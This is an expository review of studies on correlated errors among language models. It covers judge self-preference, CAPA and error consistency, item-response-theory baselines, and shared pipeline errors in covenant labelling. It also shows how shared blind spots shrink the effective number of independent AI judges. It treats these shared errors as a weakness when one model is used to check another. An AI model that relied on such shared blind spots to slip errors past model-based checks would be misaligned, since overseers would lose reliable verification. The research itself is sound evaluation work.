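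In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had judges from four model families compare answers from the same four families. They tested whether each family's answers got more support from its own judge than from the other three, which holds the quality of the answers fixed. All four families got more support from their own judge, by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points. Controlling for human judgments of quality did not reduce the effect.

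Awuni and colleagues also looked for an explanation of the family effect. Similarity in style between the judge's own answers and those it was judging had no predictive value, but the probability the judge assigned to the text did, and adding it to the analysis reduced the family effect by 61%. Judges may therefore prefer text that they would have been likely to write, which is different from making the same mistakes on an exam. They didn't measure CAPA, so their results support a bias towards related models without establishing that shared errors cause it.

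Kuai, Jiang and colleagues (2026) come closer to testing shared errors in *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias*. They measured how often 18 models failed together on one set of questions, then had three of them judge answers to another set. Judges tended to approve more wrong answers from models whose errors overlapped with their own beyond what the questions' difficulty would predict (rank correlation about 0.5). Plain agreement on wrong answers had no such relationship (−0.11).

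Their measure of bias, the drop in the share of approved answers that are correct, has a weakness. This share falls for any weak model, because a weak model gives the judge more wrong answers to approve. Together, the three studies make it likely that judges favour models related to them, but the role of shared errors is much less certain.

### Learning from a different model

Similarity should also matter when one model learns from another, since a student gains little from a teacher whose knowledge it already has. Goel and colleagues tested this with weak-to-strong training, in which a larger model (the student) learns from labels produced by a smaller one (the supervisor). The student often ends up more accurate than its supervisor. They used four supervisors with one to three billion parameters, three students with seven to nine billion, and 15 language tasks with two possible answers,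 for a total of 180 training runs. On average, the students' accuracy rose from 75.1% to 82.5%, compared with 79.2% for the supervisors.

Students gained more on tasks where they had been less similar to their supervisors. The correlation between CAPA and the gain was −0.85, but it weakened to −0.35 when the researchers controlled for the accuracy gap between supervisor and student. Similarity alone therefore accounts for roughly 70% of the variation in gains, but only about 12% of the variation left after controlling for the accuracy gap.

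Even the smaller correlation is less certain than its p-value, below 0.01, suggests. Goel and colleagues note that similarity varied mostly by task and little between pairs of models on the same task. The 180 runs therefore contain much less independent information than their number implies, perhaps not much more than the 15 tasks. They also report dropping three weaker supervisors after training on their labels made some students worse, so the result applies only to supervisors good enough to help.

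The probabilities added little here. With two possible answers, the discrete version of CAPA is the same as error consistency, and according to the appendix, the full version was not much better at predicting gains. The Jensen-Shannon measure gave the same trend with more noise.

Another part of the experiment provides more direct evidence that students learned from their supervisors' different knowledge. For comparison, the researchers also trained each student on the true labels. On test questions that this version got wrong but the supervisor got right, the student trained on the supervisor's labels was right 42% of the time. When the supervisor was wrong too, that student was right only about 12% of the time, which is close to the rate at which answers flip when a model trains on a different random half of the data. The 30-point difference must come largely from what the supervisor knew.

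### The same model in twenty languages

CAPA can also compare a model with itself under different conditions. Mishra and colleagues gave eight Gemma and Qwen models the same 13,844 multiple-choice questions in 20 languages and treated each language as a separate rater. Larger and more accurate models answered more consistently across languages, and consistency was higher in science and mathematics than in the humanities. Each model agreed more with itself across languages than with other models in the same language.

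The researchers repeated the analysis with Cohen's kappa and Scott's pi, which makes it possible to see what the correction for accuracy changes.

| Correlation of average agreement with | CAPA | Cohen's kappa | Scott's pi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model size | 0.79 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Model accuracy | 0.79 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Number of Wikipedia articles in the language | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.93 |

The top two rows concern one model's consistency across languages, and the last concerns agreement between different models in one language. Kappa's correlation of 0.97 with accuracy would be expected if accurate models agreed mainly because they were right. The lower figure for CAPA suggests that its correction removed part of this effect and that some relationship with accuracy remains. The size of the remaining relationship is quite uncertain, because there were only eight models and no check on whether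 the larger ones were also more confident.

Mishra and colleagues say that all their results hold for the other coefficients. The one exception is that, with Cohen's kappa, the smallest Qwen model was not significantly more consistent with itself than with other models (p = 0.06).

A habit unrelated to knowledge could also make a model look consistent across languages. If a model tends to choose option A when unsure, it will do so in every language, and CAPA will count the matching guesses as agreement beyond chance because its baseline spreads wrong answers evenly. Models with different habits would not match it. Shuffling the options separately for each language and comparing answers by content instead of by letter would show how much of the consistency remains.

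## Question difficulty and the choice of baseline

CAPA and error consistency correct for how many questions each model gets right, but their baselines treat every question as equally hard. If the same questions tend to be hard for different models, the models' errors will coincide even if the models have nothing else in common. This could affect the best-known finding made with CAPA, that more capable models make more similar mistakes.

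### The capability trend

Goel and colleagues took 130 open-weight models from a public leaderboard and compared their answers on two multiple-choice benchmarks, MMLU-Pro (11,828 questions after filtering) and 23 tasks from Big-Bench Hard (BBH), a set of difficult reasoning problems. They sorted the models by accuracy into five groups of about equal size. They then averaged each model's CAPA with the others in its group, leaving out models from the same developer because companies often build one model from another.

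Average similarity rose with accuracy on both benchmarks. It rose in all 14 MMLU-Pro subjects and in most of the BBH tasks, which had at most 250 questions each. Error consistency and the discrete version of CAPA also rose, so the trend doesn't depend on stronger models being more confident. Jensen-Shannon similarity stayed flat, possibly because weak models often spread their probability almost evenly over the options, which makes their outputs nearly identical.

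Goel and colleagues consider the trend a safety concern because people may come to rely on AI systems to check each other just as those systems begin to share more blind spots. *Three Ceilings* (2026), an economic analysis of markets for expert services, assumes that as models become more capable, their individual errors disappear faster than the errors they share. It cites Goel and colleagues and a second study from 2025 as evidence.

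### Agreement when both models are wrong

The second study, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), measures how often two models choose the same wrong option on questions they both got wrong. Its baseline is a random choice among the wrong options, which gives an expected agreement of 1/3 on a four-option question.

| | Hugging Face leaderboard | HELM leaderboard |
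|---|---|---|
| Models | 349 | 71 |
| Questions | 12,032 | 14,042 |
| Agreement expected from random wrong answers | 0.127 | 0.333 |
| Average agreement found | 0.423 | 0.60 |
| Pairs above the baseline | 100% | 97.5% |

The Hugging Face baseline is lower because most of its questions have ten options. HELM, which Stanford runs, includes many commercial models.

Kim and colleagues then used regression to find which pairs of models agreed most. On HELM, two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed on their joint errors 13.5 percentage points more often than two average models did. On Hugging Face the difference was 5 points, compared with about 7 for sharing a developer and 8 for sharing a base architecture.

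Two models on HELM agree so closely when both are wrong that the choice of baseline hardly matters. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X v3 were both wrong on the same roughly 3,100 questions, about 22% of the total, and gave the same wrong answer on all but about four of them. Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement that the two models were related.

They also had 20 models rate how well résumés fitted job descriptions, and correlated the models' errors, defined as the model's rating minus a human's. The correlation averaged about 0.65 for pairs of models from different companies. This is weaker evidence, because subtracting the same human rating from both models' ratings creates a correlation by itself. If the two models and the human all gave unrelated ratings with the same spread, the errors would still correlate at 0.5.

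Like CAPA's, the multiple-choice baseline incorrectly assumes that wrong options are equally tempting. On a four-option exam, independent models would reach the 0.60 found on HELM if about three-quarters of all wrong answers went to the most tempting wrong option.

Tempting wrong options could also produce the capability trend. Suppose half the questions on an exam are obscure, so that wrong answers spread evenly over three options, and the other half are traps, where everyone who errs picks the same option. Suppose also that models' errors are independent on each question. Weak models fail equally often on both kinds, so when two of them both err, they pick the same option (1/3 + 1)/2 = 67% of the time. Strong models fail three times as often on the traps as on the obscure questions, so nine in ten of their joint errors are on traps, and they pick the same wrong option in 93% of joint errors.

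Kim and colleagues acknowledge in their conclusion that some questions are harder than others and that more accurate models may tend to choose wrong options that are closer to correct. They leave a measure that allows for this to future work.

### How difficulty alone produces agreement

Their measure ignores how often two models fail together, so it is sensitive only to the appeal of the wrong options. Error consistency and CAPA are also sensitive to the difficulty of the question. Suppose half the questions on an exam are so easy that two models always get them right. On the other half, each model succeeds half the time, independently of the other. Both models are 75% accurate. They are both right or both wrong on all the easy questions and half the hard ones, or 75% in total. The expected figure for two models with this accuracy is 0.75² + 0.25² = 62.5%, so error consistency is 0.125/0.375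 = 0.33, even though the models' results on any given question are independent.

More generally, suppose two models have the same chance as each other of answering any given question correctly, and their errors are otherwise independent. Their error consistency is then the variance of that chance across questions, divided by $a(1-a)$, where $a$ is their accuracy, so it is zero only if all questions are equally hard for them. The same formula gives CAPA between two copies of a model.

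A similar calculation shows how difficulty could make similarity rise with capability. Suppose an exam with ten options per question has a fixed order of difficulty. Each model answers the easiest share $k$ of the questions correctly and guesses at random on the rest. For two models with the same $k$, discrete CAPA equals $k/(1+k)$, which rises with $k$.

| Share of answers both models know | Accuracy | Observed agreement | Chance agreement | Discrete CAPA |
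|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| 25% | 32.5% | 0.325 | 0.156 | 0.20 |
| 50% | 55% | 0.55 | 0.325 | 0.33 |
| 75% | 77.5% | 0.775 | 0.606 | 0.43 |
| 90% | 91% | 0.91 | 0.829 | 0.47 |

The weakest models score zero because they guess every time, which makes all questions equally hard for them. Stronger models score higher because both models in a pair can answer more of the questions. No models in this example share a misconception, and their wrong answers match no more often than random guesses would.

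To check the effect of difficulty, Goel and colleagues sorted the questions into bands by the share of models that answered correctly and calculated average similarity within each band. Average similarity was about the same in every band, with a slight rise for the hardest questions, and they concluded that difficulty was not a significant confounder.

Their result counts against the simple example in the table, since models that only guess on hard questions would show no similarity there. But they averaged over models of all capability levels, so the check does not show whether similarity still rises with capability among equally hard questions, which is the trend in dispute. Difficulty could also produce the overall score even if similarity is constant across bands. In the example of the two models with 75% accuracy, error consistency is 0.33 over the whole exam, but zero within the hard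 half and undefined within the easy half. A useful check would compare similarity within bands with similarity over all questions.

### Item response theory

*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) includes question difficulty in the baseline. "Monoculture" is the paper's term for models whose outputs agree strikingly often. Nikhil Garg also co-wrote the earlier paper by Kim and colleagues, so the criticism comes partly from someone who helped to establish the trend.

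They used item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the ability of the test-takers and the difficulty of the questions together. In their version, the probability that model $j$ answers question $i$ correctly is

$$p_{ij} = \Phi(a_i\theta_j + b_i)$$

Here $\theta_j$ is the model's ability and $b_i$ is the question's easiness. The discrimination, $a_i$, measures how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability. With a discrimination of 1, two questions would give the following probabilities.

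| Ability of the model | Easy question ($b$ = 1) | Hard question ($b$ = −1) |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 50% | 2% |
| 0 | 84% | 16% |
| 1 | 98% | 50% |

The baseline assumes that models succeed or fail independently once these probabilities are given. To find agreement beyond it, Jo and colleagues scored each answer 1 if right and 0 if wrong, subtracted the predicted probability, and correlated the residuals between models.

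If two models each had a 50% chance of answering a question correctly and both failed, each residual is −0.5 and the product is +0.25. If only one failed, the product is −0.25. If both failed a question on which each had a 98% chance, the product is 0.96, so a joint failure on an easy question is much stronger evidence of similarity. In the example with the easy and hard halves, the residuals are zero on the easy questions and their products cancel out on the hard ones, so excess correlation is zero, as it should be.

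### Two leaderboards reanalyzed

Jo and colleagues applied this to data very similar to those of Kim and colleagues: 72 models from HELM on MMLU, the exam from which MMLU-Pro was developed, and 451 models from Hugging Face on MMLU-Pro. They compared four baselines. One came from Kim and colleagues and one from Goel and colleagues. The other two came from item response theory, one assigning the same difficulty to every question and the other estimating a separate difficulty for each.

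Letting question difficulty vary in the baseline shrank most of the excess correlations and turned some negative. On HELM, the excess virtually disappeared. In the main analysis, each answer option had its own parameters, so the baseline could also account for tempting wrong options. The results were much the same with only one set of parameters per question.

This is good evidence that the earlier baselines were too low, but the near-disappearance of the excess is less informative than it seems. When a question has its own freely fitted difficulty, the fit adjusts until the predicted number of models that answer it correctly is close to the actual number. The residuals on each question then nearly cancel, and if they sum to zero over $m$ models,

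$$0 = \Big(\sum_j r_{ij}\Big)^2 = \sum_j r_{ij}^2 + \sum_{j \neq l} r_{ij}\,r_{il}$$

The squares are positive, so the products between different models must be negative on average. With equal variances, the average correlation is $-1/(m-1)$, or about −0.014 for 72 models. The cancellation is only approximate in the version Jo and colleagues fitted, but the average excess over all pairs must still be close to zero for almost any data. The method can therefore detect that some pairs are more alike than others, but not that all the models are alike.

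### A uniform set of models

This method's estimate of a question's difficulty depends on both the question and the models chosen. Suppose ten models learned the same misconception from the same text and all fail the same 100 questions. If a researcher fits the baseline to these ten alone, the 100 questions look extremely hard, the predicted probabilities of a correct answer fall almost to zero, and the baseline attributes the shared failures to difficulty.

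We can now add ten models with the same overall accuracy that get those 100 questions right and fail a different 100. Half of the twenty models succeed on each of these questions, so the baseline predicts 50%. The original ten all have residuals of −0.5 on the first 100, so the product for any pair of them is +0.25. This positive product now shows their similarity, although none of their answers have changed.

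Jo and colleagues found the same thing in their second experiment, in which they varied the set of models. The method was least reliable when the models really were alike, because it attributed their agreement to extremely easy or extremely hard questions. They also prove a bound on this kind of error. If the predictions from two sets of parameters differ by at most $\varepsilon$ in total, the parameters themselves can differ by up to $C\varepsilon/\sqrt{h}$, where $C$ is a constant. Here $h$ measures how varied the models and questions are, so cutting it to a quarter doubles the possible error.

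They therefore reach no conclusion about HELM. When they allowed for two kinds of ability instead of one, the HELM models still fell along a single line, and their positions on it closely matched their overall accuracy. One ability per model and one difficulty per question seem to describe these data well. But if all the models were trained similarly, there is no contrasting group that would reveal which questions this kind of model tends to fail.

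*Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026), a small study of ten models and 62 questions, has a result that also depends on which models are in the baseline. It divides the models into a group whose answers deviated little and a "ceiling" group whose answers deviated a lot. Within the ceiling group, deviations on individual questions still correlated at 0.84 on average after the researchers controlled for each question's mean, and they conclude that the similarity goes beyond difficulty. But that mean combines two very different groups, so controlling for it doesn't remove whatever sets the ceiling group apart. The same pairs could have had a much lower correlation with a different selection of models.

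### A baseline that explains everything

Adding detail to a baseline can only reduce the unexplained correlation. Jo and colleagues prove that there is no natural point at which to stop adding it, because a detailed enough baseline explains any correlation.

Any pattern of agreement between models can be described as independent models answering a mixture of question types. With two models, every question belongs to one of four types: both succeed, only the first succeeds, only the second succeeds, or both fail. Within each type, both results are fixed, and fixed results are trivially independent. For $m$ models, $2^m$ types are always enough.

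In practice, the correlations disappear well before that. Jo and colleagues raised the number of ability dimensions in steps from 1 to 64, and the residual correlations fell towards zero on both leaderboards. With 64 dimensions for the 72 HELM models, the baseline can describe almost every model separately.

The theorem implies that answers alone can't establish whether a correlation comes from the models or from the questions. Researchers first have to decide what the baseline may explain. This doesn't mean that the correlation is an illusion or that all baselines are equally good. The proof defines its types of question by the models' own results, so assigning a question to the type "both fail" only restates that both failed. A baseline with one difficulty per question rests on a much stronger claim, that one scale of ability accounts for every model's pattern of successes, and data can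 contradict that claim.

The Hugging Face data do contradict it. With two ability dimensions, the 451 models formed two clusters that were only weakly related to overall accuracy. Jo and colleagues checked whether one cluster was better at, say, mathematics and the other at reading, and found no support for this. The clusters matched the models' origins much better, such as their contributor and model family. A second dimension would have absorbed this pattern, but they argue that a baseline should not remove the effect of common origins, because that effect is part of what a study of similarity is meant to detect. They conclude that there is some monoculture in this set.

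### Similarity that difficulty does not explain

Other studies have also found similarity between related models after allowing for question difficulty. *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (2026) fitted a one-ability model of the same kind and correlated the residuals for 276 pairs of LLMs. The two highest correlations were between two Phi models and between two Llama models.

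A researcher can also avoid setting an absolute baseline by comparing pairs of models that answer the same questions. The difficulty of the questions then can't easily explain why one pair shares more errors than another pair with the same accuracies. Tieman and Markou used this approach with 38 models. They measured how much two models' replies to 100 open-ended prompts differed, based on how poorly the replies compressed together, and tested whether this difference predicted shared wrong answers on ten unrelated benchmarks. It did on all ten, after they controlled for the models' accuracies and for differences in the meaning of the replies. The average partial correlation was modest, at −0.22 (95% interval −0.31 to −0.12).

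They also replaced the assumption that wrong answers spread evenly. For each pair, they used the other 36 models to estimate how often two wrong answers to the same question coincide, so a tempting wrong option raises the baseline. However, their formula for how often two models should both be wrong uses only each model's overall error rate, so it doesn't correct for question difficulty. The two models with 75% accuracy are both wrong on a third of the questions that at least one gets wrong, while the formula predicts a seventh. Ignoring difficulty inflates the scores, but it matters less for their main result, which compares pairs.

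Goel and colleagues' comparison of Falcon, Llama and Mistral models also suggests that agreement depends on the models as well as the questions. One of the Falcon models, Falcon Mamba 7B, does not use the transformer design that most language models use.

| CAPA between | Base models | Instruction-tuned models |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon Mamba and the Falcon transformer | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| Falcon Mamba and Llama or Mistral | 0.01 to 0.02 | 0.06 to 0.07 |
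| The Falcon transformer and Llama or Mistral | 0.02 to 0.04 | 0.16 to 0.17 |

They conclude that a different architecture may not be enough to increase diversity. The figures seem more encouraging, since the instruction-tuned Mamba model was less than half as similar to Llama and Mistral as the Falcon transformer was. But only one Mamba model was tested, so the difference could easily come from its training data or its level of confidence.

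These comparisons all concern differences between pairs. Numerical questions can provide evidence about errors common to every model, because a numerical error has a direction. A hard question should make estimates less accurate, but if difficulty were the only cause, some models would guess too high and others too low. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), 15 models made rough estimates of unknown quantities and tended to be wrong in the same direction on the same questions. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.83, or between 0.64 and 0.67 with methods that give less weight to extreme values.

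Something other than difficulty must have made the models err in the same direction. The study lists similar training text, the way the questions were written, and mistakes in the answer key as possible causes. Mistakes in the key are probably not the main cause, since removing the 5.5% of questions with suspect answers changed the models' average error per question by only 5.3%. Models from the same family were not noticeably more alike than others. A baseline that gave each question its own average error would therefore have accounted for nearly all of this similarity, leaving almost no excess correlation.

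### Choosing what the baseline may explain

Jo and colleagues recommend that researchers decide on theoretical grounds, before they fit anything, which causes of agreement count as expected. A researcher who picks the baseline afterwards can make similarity appear or disappear almost at will. They recommend that researchers then repeat the analysis with every baseline they consider reasonable and look for the reason if the results differ. They also recommend using a varied set of models and questions.

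Agreement between people is another possible baseline. *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (2026) compares agreement between models with agreement between human readers on a single scale. Both groups judge the same material, so any ambiguity in it affects both. The comparison doesn't fully control for difficulty, since a question may be hard for models and easy for people, but it does show whether a panel of models is less varied than the panel of people it might replace.

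The choice of baseline also affects claims about real decisions. In a simulation by Kim and colleagues, each firm used a randomly chosen model to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. With 20 firms, about 20% of the applicants got no interview at all. If the firms had ranked applicants at random, the share would have been 0.75²⁰, or 0.3%. But the random baseline treats all applicants as equally suitable, just as the simpler exam baselines treat all questions as equally hard. As Kim and colleagues note, some résumés may be a poor fit for the job, and careful recruiters working independently would reject many of the same people.

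Gorecki and Hardt (2025), in *Monoculture or Multiplicity*, found less exclusion in a broader test of 50 models on six prediction tasks, with four versions of the prompt. The models were similar, but it was rare for every model to reject the same person. Rewording the prompt produced some variety even in a single model's answers. Gorecki and Hardt place current models between the extremes of behaving like a single model and giving everyone a different answer.

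When one model is used to check another, the immediate risk is that both are wrong on the same question, and that risk doesn't depend on the baseline. In the example with the easy and hard halves, each model is wrong on 25% of all questions, but when the first is wrong, the second is also wrong half the time. The checker misses these shared errors whether they come from hard questions or from similar training.

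The remedy depends on why the models fail together. If the cause is similar training, a model with different training should catch more of the errors. If the questions are simply hard, another model of the same ability won't help much, and the user needs a stronger model or a human expert. *CogGym* (2026), which compares models with people on experiments from cognitive science, found that Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tended to do badly on the same experiments. It attributes this both to the difficulty of the tasks and to limitations the models share, and concludes that switching to another family of models is unlikely to be enough. The correlation between two models can't separate these explanations. Testing a model with very different training on the experiments where both did badly would be a more direct way to tell them apart.

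## Errors that all the models share

When all the models give the same wrong answer to a question, they agree perfectly. Gun (2026), in *When Multi-LLM Agreement Misses Shared Errors*, explains why no comparison between the models can expose such an error and estimates how many there were in a real data set.

### Why a shared error cancels

Gun writes each model's output as the sum of the true value, an error common to all the models, and an error specific to that model. Suppose a loan is worth $100 million and a faulty instruction makes every model report $10 million too little. If one model also has a specific error of +$2 million and another has one of −$1 million, they report $92 million and $89 million. The outputs differ by $3 million, which is the difference between the specific errors. This difference would be the same whatever the common error was, because subtracting one output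 from the other cancels both the true value and the common error.

With yes-or-no labels, each error either reverses the answer or has no effect on it. One company's annual report in Gun's sample states no debt limit in its main text, but an attached credit agreement caps the company's leverage ratio at 4.00 to 1.00. The correct answer to whether the filing states a numerical limit is therefore yes, but a rule that counts only the main text changes every model's answer to no.

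| Common error | Error specific to B | A's answer | B's answer | Do they agree? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | none | yes | yes | yes |
| flips both | none | no | no | yes |
| none | flips B | yes | no | no |
| flips both | flips B | no | yes | no |

Agreement depends only on the second column. In the last row, B is right because its own error cancels the shared one. A majority vote with two more models like A would overrule B.

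### Loan covenants in 15,600 filings

A covenant is a condition in a loan contract, often a limit on the borrower's debt. Gun had four open-weight models flag numerical covenant thresholds in 15,600 annual reports that US companies filed between 2000 and 2025. All four followed the same instructions and read the same passages, selected by fixed keyword rules. Gun at first counted only thresholds in the main text, then changed that one rule, without rerunning the models, to also count those in attached loan contracts.

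The change raised each model's positive rate, which had been 20% to 22%, by 2.6 to 3.0 percentage points. Disagreement between pairs of models, which had been 5.3% to 6.2%, moved by at most 0.3 points. It changed most for Gemma 4 26B and Nemotron 3 Super. Both models switched from no to yes on 2.38% of filings, which can't affect their disagreement, while new disagreements appeared on 0.64% and old ones disappeared on 0.34%.

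The size of the trend depends on whether attachments are counted. With the main text alone, the share of companies disclosing a threshold rose by about 13 percentage points between 2000–2006 and 2020–2025. With attachments included, it rose by less than 8. All four models agreed on the trend under either rule.

To look for errors that remained after the change, Gun had two other language models, from Anthropic and OpenAI, read 420 of the filings in full. Gun then settled the cases where those two disagreed. Of the 140 filings where all four original models had said yes, 138 did state a threshold. Where all four had said no, Gun estimates that 5.2% stated one (95% interval 2.5% to 9.2%). All four models missed about one in eight of the filings that had a threshold, and a person reviewing only the disagreements among the four would not have seen any of these.

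The readers found 16 such misses in their sample, and Gun traced all of them to rules that the models shared. In five, the keyword rules had left out the relevant passage. In one, all four models had found the threshold, but the sentence stating it ran across a page break. Each model's quotation omitted the page number and header, so an automatic check failed to find it in the source and discarded all four answers.

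Half of the misses are less clearly errors, because they involve kinds of clause that Gun wanted to count but had not told the models to record as covenants. If only ordinary tests that a borrower must meet at regular dates count, the 5% falls to about 1%. The study is therefore strong evidence about models that share a pipeline, but it provides little evidence about whether separately trained models have the same misconceptions. Its two readers were also language models, so the estimate is too low if both overlooked a threshold.

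Errors from a shared rule can also show up as disagreement. Another of Gun's rules discarded a threshold if the model had tagged the contract as something other than a loan. Removing this rule raised positive rates by 1.1 to 3.9 points and lowered disagreement by 1.7 to 2.9 points, because the models had applied the tag differently. In 56 filings, though, the errors did not show up as disagreement, because all four models had discarded every threshold they found. The readers confirmed that each of those filings contained a real loan covenant.

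### Kappa rises and AC1 falls

Chance-corrected coefficients depend on the positive rates as well as on disagreement, so they did change when the attachments began to count. In all six pairs of models, Cohen's kappa rose by 0.008 to 0.016 and Gwet's AC1 fell by 0.004 to 0.009.

The published rates for Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 show the effect almost in isolation, because this pair's disagreement hardly changed.

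| | Main text only | With attachments |
|---|---|---|
| Positive rates | 20.0% and 22.2% | 23.0% and 24.8% |
| Disagreement | 6.12% | 6.11% |
| Kappa's chance agreement | 0.667 | 0.636 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.816 | 0.832 |
| AC1's chance agreement | 0.333 | 0.363 |
| AC1 | 0.908 | 0.904 |

Let $D$ be the disagreement and $m$ the positive rate, which is nearly the same for both models. AC1's chance agreement is then about $2m(1-m)$ and kappa's is about one minus that, so

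$$\kappa = 1 - \frac{D}{2m(1-m)} \qquad\qquad \text{AC1} = 1 - \frac{D}{1-2m(1-m)}$$

As $m$ rises towards one half, $2m(1-m)$ grows, so the same disagreement lowers kappa less and AC1 more. If "yes" had been the more common label, the coefficients would have moved the other way.

The fall in AC1 and the rise in kappa are not evidence about accuracy. All four models had switched from no to yes on 310 filings, and the readers found a real threshold in 98 of the 100 they checked. AC1 fell even though the data had improved, and kappa would have risen by exactly as much if all the new positives had been false.

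### Inferring the truth from the labels

In 1979, Dawid and Skene published a method for estimating raters' error rates without an answer key. It can start from the majority label of each item and calculate how often each rater disagrees with it. It then re-estimates the true labels, giving more weight to the raters who seem more accurate, and repeats the two steps until the estimates settle. The method assumes that, among items with the same true label, the raters make their errors independently.

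Gun fitted this model to the four models' labels and estimated their sensitivity at between 0.87 and 0.93. If four models each miss about 10% of the thresholds independently, all four will miss the same one about once in 10,000 times (0.1⁴). The fitted model therefore put the probability that a unanimous "no" was wrong below 0.01%, while according to the readers about 5% were wrong. When the rule changed so that attachments counted, the change appeared in the fitted model as a rise in the true share of companies with a threshold, from about 22% to 25%.

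More data of the same kind would not help, because a filing with no threshold gets the same four labels as a filing whose threshold every model misses through a shared error. Gun's fitted model did match the data poorly, since for every pair of AI models, both answered yes more often than it predicted. This is evidence that the errors aren't independent, but it doesn't show which labels are wrong.

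Errors that only some of the judges share cause a different problem. In an example from *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026), two of three judges have similar training and tend to make the same mistakes. A method that assumes independence counts their matching votes as two pieces of evidence and can choose the wrong label, even with each judge's exact error rates. Modelling the correlation can correct the double counting. But if the errors may depend on each other in any way, the labels no longer determine the error rates, and *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (2026) gives only bounds.

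Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, obtain one such bound from contradictions. They ask two models separately whether sixty-one is larger than seventy-two and whether it is smaller. A model that accepts both claims must be wrong about one, so if both models accept both, they share an error, which can be detected without an answer key. On three data sets, after an adjustment for the models' tendency to say yes, between 8% and 37% of the claims that both models in a typical pair accepted were false. Contradictions proved that at least 2% to 11% were false. The method misses the rest because a model that accepts the false claim and rejects the true one does not contradict itself.

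### Errors measured against known answers

When the answers are known, researchers can measure each model's errors directly and correlate them. Spiro (2026) did this in *The Oracle's Fingerprint* with 568 resolved questions from the forecasting website Metaculus. Three fairly old models, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, each gave a probability that an event would happen. The signed error is that probability minus the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't.

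The pairwise correlations between the three models' errors were 0.82, 0.75 and 0.74, averaging 0.77. The models may have seen some of the outcomes in training, but the average was 0.78 without the 154 questions where this seemed likely. Spiro concludes that the models work like a single oracle with some noise.

As with the errors in the résumé ratings, the shared reference value alone can produce a correlation this high. Suppose half the events happen and two models produce forecasts that are unrelated to the events and to each other, with a standard deviation of 0.25. The outcome adds 0.25 to the variance of each error and the forecast adds 0.0625, so the errors correlate at 0.25/0.3125 = 0.80. Calculating the correlation separately for events that happened and events that didn't would remove this effect. Spiro compares the models' correlation with correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 between human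 forecasters, but those come from another study. Doing the same calculation for people on these 568 questions would be much more informative.

A correlation also leaves out any error that is the same on every question, because it subtracts each model's average first. All three models overestimated how often events would happen, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, and this shared error contributes nothing to the correlation of 0.77.

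### The effective number of voters

Correlated errors matter most when people combine several models in the hope that the models' errors will cancel. The survey statistician Leslie Kish dealt with a similar problem in the 1960s. Neighbors in a survey gave similar answers, so they provided less information than the same number of unrelated people.

Suppose $N$ voters have errors with the same variance $\sigma^2$, and the errors of any two voters have a correlation of $r$. The variance of their average error contains $N$ terms of $\sigma^2$ and $N(N-1)$ terms of $r\sigma^2$, one for each ordered pair, all divided by $N^2$:

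$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{average}) = \frac{N\sigma^2 + N(N-1)\,r\sigma^2}{N^2} = \sigma^2\,\frac{1+(N-1)r}{N}$$

The average of $n$ independent voters would have a variance of $\sigma^2/n$. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of independent voters:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1+(N-1)r}$$

With $r$ at zero, this is $N$, and with $r$ at one, it is 1. However many voters join, it can't exceed $1/r$.

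For right-or-wrong answers, $r$ is the correlation between two judges' errors, and it equals error consistency if the judges are equally accurate. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) measured $r$ on questions that invite common misconceptions. Two runs of the same model had an average $r$ of 0.679, so ten copies count as 10/(1 + 9 × 0.679), or about 1.4 independent voters. Two different models had an average $r$ of 0.396, so ten different models would count as about 2.2.

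AI judges from different companies do about as well. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) had nine judges from seven model families decide whether one sentence follows from another, and compared their answers with the majority answer of 100 people. *SynthAVE* (2026) checked product data with a panel of 21 judge configurations, some of which differed only in their instructions.

| Panel | Voters | Average $r$ | Effective number | Limit, $1/r$ |
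|---|---|---|---|---|
| Begin and colleagues, copies of one model | 10 | 0.679 | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| Begin and colleagues, different models | 10 | 0.396 | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| Spiro, three forecasters | 3 | 0.771 | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| Kohli, nine judges | 9 | 0.391 | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| *SynthAVE*, 21 configurations | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 | 2.8 |

Spiro gives 1.3 as the effective number for three models, but that is the limit for infinitely many.

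Adding copies does little in practice either. Begin and colleagues had 5 to 40 copies of one model bet against each other in a simulated market. The market's accuracy stayed between 66% and 70%, while a single copy reached 70%. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) took repeated votes from one small judge, and accuracy rose from 46.3% with one vote to 48.2% with five.

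Some of the correlation seems to come from late in training. Begin and colleagues compared two sizes of Tulu 3, an open model, before and after training on people's preferences between pairs of answers. That step raised $r$ from 0.56 to 0.80 in the smaller model and from 0.47 to 0.75 in the larger one.

The effective number depends on what the panel is for. Li, Yu and Li (2026) found in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* that panels of 32 judges counted as 2.0 to 2.2 voters when each label was simply right or wrong. When the aim was to reproduce how people's labels were divided on each item, the same panels did as well as 2.3 to 3.8 randomly chosen people. People aren't independent on this measure either, since they tend to have trouble with the same ambiguous items. Kohli estimates that ten people count as 4.0 to 5.8.

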